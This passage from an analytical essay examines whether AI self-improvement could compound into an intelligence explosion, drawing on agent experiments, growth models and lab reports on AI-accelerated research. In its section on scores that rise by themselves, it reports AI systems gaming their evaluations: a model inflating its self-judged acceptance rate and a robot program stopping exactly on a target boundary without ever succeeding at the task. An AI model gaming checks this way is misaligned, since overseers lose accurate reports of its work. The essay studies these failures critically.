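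The other test is in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). The paper argues that diminishing returns can turn into accelerating ones only if the agents a system discovers are better at driving further improvement than the agent that discovered them, and it calls this comparison an ignition test. One group of three runs used a discovered agent as the improver, and another group of three used an agent that people had engineered. Every run started from the same program and lasted 50 steps. According to Chen and colleagues' audit, the group with the discovered agent finished at 0.780 and the group with the engineered agent at 0.782.

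The researchers call this inconclusive, which is fair for three runs per group. The result still makes a large advantage for the discovered agent unlikely in that setting.

The deliberately primitive original improver in *Hyperagents* was the easiest to beat, and the one that people had engineered was the hardest. This fits the idea that improvers, like other designs, get harder to improve as they get better. But the tests are too few to establish a pattern, and they used different tasks, scores and language models.

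Ishibashi and colleagues come closer to testing several steps of self-improvement in a row. According to Chen and colleagues, they applied the improvers from three successive rounds to the same starting model, and the later improvers did better. They did not state that the improvers had equal budgets, so the later ones may have had more trials.

A stricter test would also check why a revised improver is better. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes two conditions. The revised improver must beat its predecessor on failures it has never seen. It must also beat a version revised from the same predecessor without the knowledge the system has gained. Meeting the second condition would show that the system had learned something useful for improving itself, and that the language model hadn't just produced a better revision by chance.

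### The language model underneath

In STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, the language model stays fixed during a run. This makes the experiments easier to interpret, because a better model can't be the cause of the gains. But a fixed model also limits what the experiments can show about an explosion. If the code around a model wastes half of its ability, better code can recover that half, but any further gains must come from elsewhere.

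The fixed model may also be the source of the new heuristics. Keeping a record of results and writing notes on failures are ordinary engineering practice, and the language model's training data almost certainly described both. The program still had to identify them as useful, but it may have been rediscovering heuristics that people already had. If so, it could improve quickly at first and then slow down once it had used up the heuristics the model learned in training.

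Programs that also change the data used to train a model can slow down as well. Chen and colleagues' ECG-RSI trains models to read heart traces and creates new training data aimed at their mistakes. Over three rounds, its error rate on the examples that guided it fell from 40% to 21%. On seven outside benchmarks, the average gains in successive rounds were 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points, and performance on three of the seven got worse in the last round. Even if each later gain were a quarter of the one before, a slower decline than so far, all the later gains together would add only about 0.1 points. McDermott had this kind of series in mind, although three rounds are too few to say that it would continue.

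### Scores that rise by themselves

A program's test score can rise without the program improving. Suppose a program makes 99 changes to itself, none of which helps, and its test scores vary at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that if it accepts a change whenever the score beats the best so far, it will accept about four of the 99. On average, its reported score will rise by 2.5 times the typical random variation. Testing the program on new tasks that played no part in the selection would show that it had not improved.

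A biased judge creates a different problem, because new tasks don't help if the same judge scores them. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou in which a language model learned from its own judgements of its answers. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94% while the share that was correct stayed at 20%, so the model, like EURISKO's H59, gained credit without doing better work. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers.

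The problem also occurs with physical tasks. Wang's robotics program, another of Chen and colleagues' cases, accepted a new skill only after the skill passed several tests. The program counted as reaching a target once it met a spherical boundary, and it learned to stop exactly on that boundary. After 123 rounds it had never succeeded at the task it was meant to learn, and people had made about two repairs to the surrounding software for every skill it accepted.

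Other gains are real but smaller than scores on the training problems suggest. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, raised its score on the 60 problems it trained on from 51% to 93%. Chen and colleagues report that the same final program gained 10 and 13 points on two other programming benchmarks. So a quarter to a third of the improvement carried over, though the comparison is inexact because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

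A program might be able to work on tasks with no fixed test if its evaluator can change. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system whose evaluators evolve together with the agents they score. The goal stays fixed within each stage but can change between stages, and the system checks each new evaluator against a fixed reference. The system seemed to produce a better writer of mathematical proofs than the one people had engineered. But the judging panel included the system's own evaluator, and without it the two proof writers scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08.

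Most current programs avoid these difficulties by working where answers are easy to check. MetaRSI surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% aimed at a target that a machine can easily check. Results from programming and mathematics may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work in AI research, where testing an idea can require a long training run.

### Short runs and early peaks

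Repeating a whole run of self-improvement takes a lot of computation, and most researchers don't do it. Of the 90 studies that claimed recursive self-improvement, 66 reported a single run or didn't give the number. Only 20 repeated the whole process and tested each result on tasks beyond those that had guided it. A single run can be lucky. When *Hyperagents* carried over only the task agent, one of its five runs gained 0.56 and two gained nothing.

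Several programs peak early. DataFoundry, which improves training data, did best after two rounds, and a third round lowered its score on financial questions from 66.1 to 58.3. On RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for AI agents that improve training data, 78% of the searches that continued past their best score ended on a worse attempt. A program that keeps an archive can return to its best version, but the later trials still use up computation without producing anything better.

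But improvement can continue for dozens of rounds, at least when the program starts from a very low level, so El Louadi's claim that gains last for only one or two cycles is too strong. Partway through one *Hyperagents* run, the program's own notes list its 62nd version as the best so far at teaching the robot to walk.

When a program levels off, the cause could be a test too easy to measure further gains, the fixed language model, or a lack of better heuristics. Researchers could distinguish these by changing one thing at a time. If the program starts improving again on a harder test of the same skill, the old test was too easy. If it improves again only with a stronger language model, the old model was holding it back. If it stays stuck in both cases until a person rewrites the improver, the program had probably failed to find the next heuristic in its chain.

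## Whether AI research speeds up faster than it gets harder

The experiments on self-improving programs run for at most a few dozen rounds, and nearly all of them leave the language model unchanged. AI companies have been improving the models themselves for years, with more and more help from AI. Their records let us compare search growth (h) with difficulty growth (g) across a whole field of research.

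### The growth equation

Economists who study this usually start with software efficiency, A. If A doubles, developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computation. What raises A is research effort, R, which combines the work of people, AI systems and experiments. In a model adapted from the economist Charles Jones,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up discovery. It is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the pace. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same effort produces growth about 24% slower after each doubling of efficiency.

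Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is called the returns to research, and it is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

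This is the waiting-time model in another form. If each doubling of A counts as one step, the work per step grows by a factor g = 2^β, and the research done per month grows by a factor h = 2^λ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, r is 1.25 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. An infinite series of doublings would then take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes six months, the first ten take 3.7 years and make software about 1,000 times as efficient. In principle, all the later doublings would take another 3.7 years.

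Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, derives the same threshold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. His r is a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is 1.1 in this example, but both versions are above 1 in exactly the same cases.

He also notes that this models an efficiency explosion, in which the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Like the waiting-time model, this one can accelerate without better heuristics if the number of trials grows fast enough.

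### Faster than exponential, without infinity

The infinitely many doublings come from treating improvement as continuous. But a better system has to be designed, built and put to work before it can help with the next one. Ord gives exact conditions for ability to become infinite in a finite time when improvement comes in separate rounds. The rounds must shrink fast enough that their lengths add up to a finite time, however large the gains are, and the gains must add up to infinity.

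Suppose each round takes a month and adds the square of current ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. That is much faster than exponential growth, but ability is finite at every date. The waiting-time model allowed only one doubling per step, so a minimum step length limited it to exponential growth. If a single round can bring several doublings, growth can keep accelerating even when the rounds stop getting shorter.

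A minimum round length therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not an explosion. It makes little difference to the first ten doublings in the example, because even the tenth takes more than three months.

### What the records suggest about r

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must be exactly offsetting the rising difficulty. In that case, r is the logarithm of efficiency's yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of research effort's yearly growth factor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that both grow about threefold a year, which makes r about 1, the borderline value.

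Their efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study by researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI. The figure covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They also list several other estimates, which give quite different values of r if research effort triples each year.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
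| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, Epoch AI's 2024 study | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2025 study | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of training, Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

With λ at 0.5, an r of 2.1 makes each doubling 17% shorter than the last, while an r of 0.4 makes it 68% longer. The figure for research effort is also uncertain, with estimates of annual staff growth at the leading companies ranging from a doubling to a tripling. If total effort only doubled each year, every value in the table would rise by more than half, and the range would be about 0.6 to 3.3.

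Nobody observes efficiency directly, so researchers usually take the gain in ability that extra computation can't explain and attribute it to better software. Any input they overlook then counts as software progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in training data. If companies bought much of that data with rapidly growing budgets, the usual figures understate research effort and overstate r.

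The method also assumes steady growth, but growth may no longer be steady. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of total spending it represents.

Historical studies by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, did not find that software progress accelerates when research effort stays fixed. The dispute is about whether AI can add effort quickly enough for progress to accelerate.

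### When chips for experiments run short

More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers, but those researchers may all have to wait for the same chips to test their ideas. The table keeps λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, and varies how strongly research effort responds to efficiency. Times are multiples of how long the first doubling takes.

| When efficiency doubles, research effort | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | First twenty |
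|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 7% shorter | 7.5 | 11 |
| Rises by 41% | 11% longer | 17 | 64 |
| Stays the same | 32% longer | 47 | 798 |

In the second row, labour and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and only labour grows. In the third, every idea needs a fixed amount of experimental computing, so extra researchers add nothing. The same r of 1.25 leads to an explosion in the first row but a lasting slowdown in the other two.

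Spending gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. If a company divides its budget well, an input that accounts for a third of research spending has about a third of the influence on research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If AI multiplied only the labor those salaries pay for, r would have to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate, and only the most optimistic figures above are that high.

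But better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so that the same chips can run more experiments. If the computing needed for every experiment fell in proportion to gains in efficiency, the first row would apply again. It won't apply if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest training runs, which keep growing. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. They also consider one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experimental computing inconclusive.

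Experiments are a large part of AI research. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and other preparatory training, and 10% for final training runs.

The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. But that feedback is slower than a change to software, and more money doesn't remove every obstacle. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

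### A loop that is not yet strong enough

Research effort may also grow because AI systems become more able, not just more numerous. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace the feedback through three links: better software makes models more able, more able models add to research effort, and more effort improves the software. If the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1, progress keeps accelerating even without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

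The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI ability by combining many tests into one scale. By one estimate, tripling software efficiency adds about seven points. If r is 1, growth will slow unless those seven points roughly triple research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare two Claude models that Anthropic released more than a year apart. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be. At the required 15% per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

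Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true loop may have been much weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest points may have contributed more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The loop could also pass the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose two parts of the training process use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts total computing by 45%, and even eliminating it would only halve the total. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall because AI can't improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an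 apple harvest. A robot that reaches only the low branches is very useful at first, but can't pick the rest of the tree.

This makes the chain argument more precise. A series of better heuristics for one part of AI research may not be enough for an intelligence explosion if another part still depends on people.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence must come from inside the companies. Most of that evidence is self-reported. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code that Anthropic published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues add that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter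 of 2026. These figures show that the work has changed, but they don't measure discoveries, and AI may simply write longer programs.

Some measures come closer to research. When Anthropic compared people's research decisions with Claude's in April 2026, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In company tests, models also beat people at optimising code, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging. A search with many trials should do best at optimisation, because each attempt can be tested quickly and reliably.

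The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In September 2026, he estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, his estimate would mean the 16 points had multiplied research effort by about 1.3 to 1.6, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a factor of four. Naam and Cunningham's team may therefore disagree largely about how far to trust the staff's figure.

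Naam's best evidence is OpenAI's record of its models' work on real research tasks. Without human help, the models succeeded on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. July's results were no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Mythos Preview had an 80% success rate on standard coding tasks of three hours. Naam accepts that the tasks differ, but the gap still suggests that ordinary tests overstate how much research AI can do alone.

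He also cites Anthropic's index of Claude's role in its research, in which Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of tasks but completed none autonomously. This is strong evidence that people were still necessary but weaker evidence about speed, because a team could work several times as fast with AI and still have a person involved in every task.

### The doubling at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

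METR came to a different view in November, after examining the company's internal data for 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain.

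If training computation kept growing at its old pace, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, training computation had been growing by a factor of four to five a year and accounted for more than half of the gains in ability. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast while computation grew at the same rate, software progress would have to become about three times as fast. This assumes that Anthropic's version of the index behaves like Epoch's.

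The estimate depends heavily on which models and tests go into it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The estimate also relies on three unreleased models. METR warned that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

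Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. Rodriguez says this included most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR made its own judgement, but it relied on Anthropic's data. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

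Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

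These findings, which came after Naam wrote, weaken his case that AI's contribution is small, but they don't show that the loop can sustain itself. Anthropic's staff, chips and spending were growing throughout, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if outside inputs stayed fixed. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), too, rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, which can itself begin before any acceleration is visible.

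Rodriguez describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. If it stays straight at the new slope, each further point takes about half as long as before, but the waits stop shrinking. In the waiting-time model, that is a single jump in h followed by growth in which h and g are equal. An explosion would require the line to keep getting steeper. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The chain argument raises the question of whether it will compound, and one doubling of the slope is not enough evidence to tell.

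One hint that AI research might speed up faster than it gets harder comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, and the newer model were less than five points ahead on the index, the gain would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% per point. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered them with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments.

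Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though METR was not confident about this.

### Telling better heuristics from more trials

We could know r precisely and still not know whether AI systems are finding better heuristics. Suppose two laboratories each make ten discoveries from 1,000 experiments in one year, and 20 discoveries the next. In the second year, the first laboratory runs 2,000 experiments, while the second still runs 1,000 but chooses them better. In the waiting-time model, the first has doubled its number of trials (m), the second has doubled the productivity of each trial (q), and h has doubled in both.

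The growth equation doesn't include q and m as separate terms. If an economist measures research effort by the number of experiments, the second laboratory seems to have higher returns to research. If she adjusts effort for quality, the better choices count as extra effort and r stays the same. Either way, she can't tell from r alone which laboratory would keep its pace if the supply of chips stopped growing. The first would have to find another source of improvement, while the second might continue as long as its heuristics kept getting better.

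Spending figures also don't separate running more trials from running better ones. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to a stronger model. If so, the money bought both more trials and better ones.

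The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, offers better data. Its participants have made 82 successive improvements, which cut the training time 33-fold, according to The Decoder. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a highly optimised version, but they made only small contributions.

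Researchers could use the contest's history to measure each part of the model separately. To measure g, they could give one AI system several past versions of the training code, from early to late, and count how many trials it needs for a 1% gain on each. To measure q, they could give an older and a newer system the same version and the same number of trials, and compare the gains. The number of trials each system completes per day on the same chips would give m.

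Newer models may have seen the winning solutions during training, which would make them seem better at searching than they are. Companies could avoid this by running the same tests on private training code that no model has seen. They could also publish how many experiments they run, how much computing each one uses and what share leads to an improvement. If the number of experiments were rising much faster than the share that succeed, a shortage of chips would be the greater threat to their pace. A success rate that kept rising as the problems got harder would be the best evidence yet that AI research has found a chain of better heuristics.
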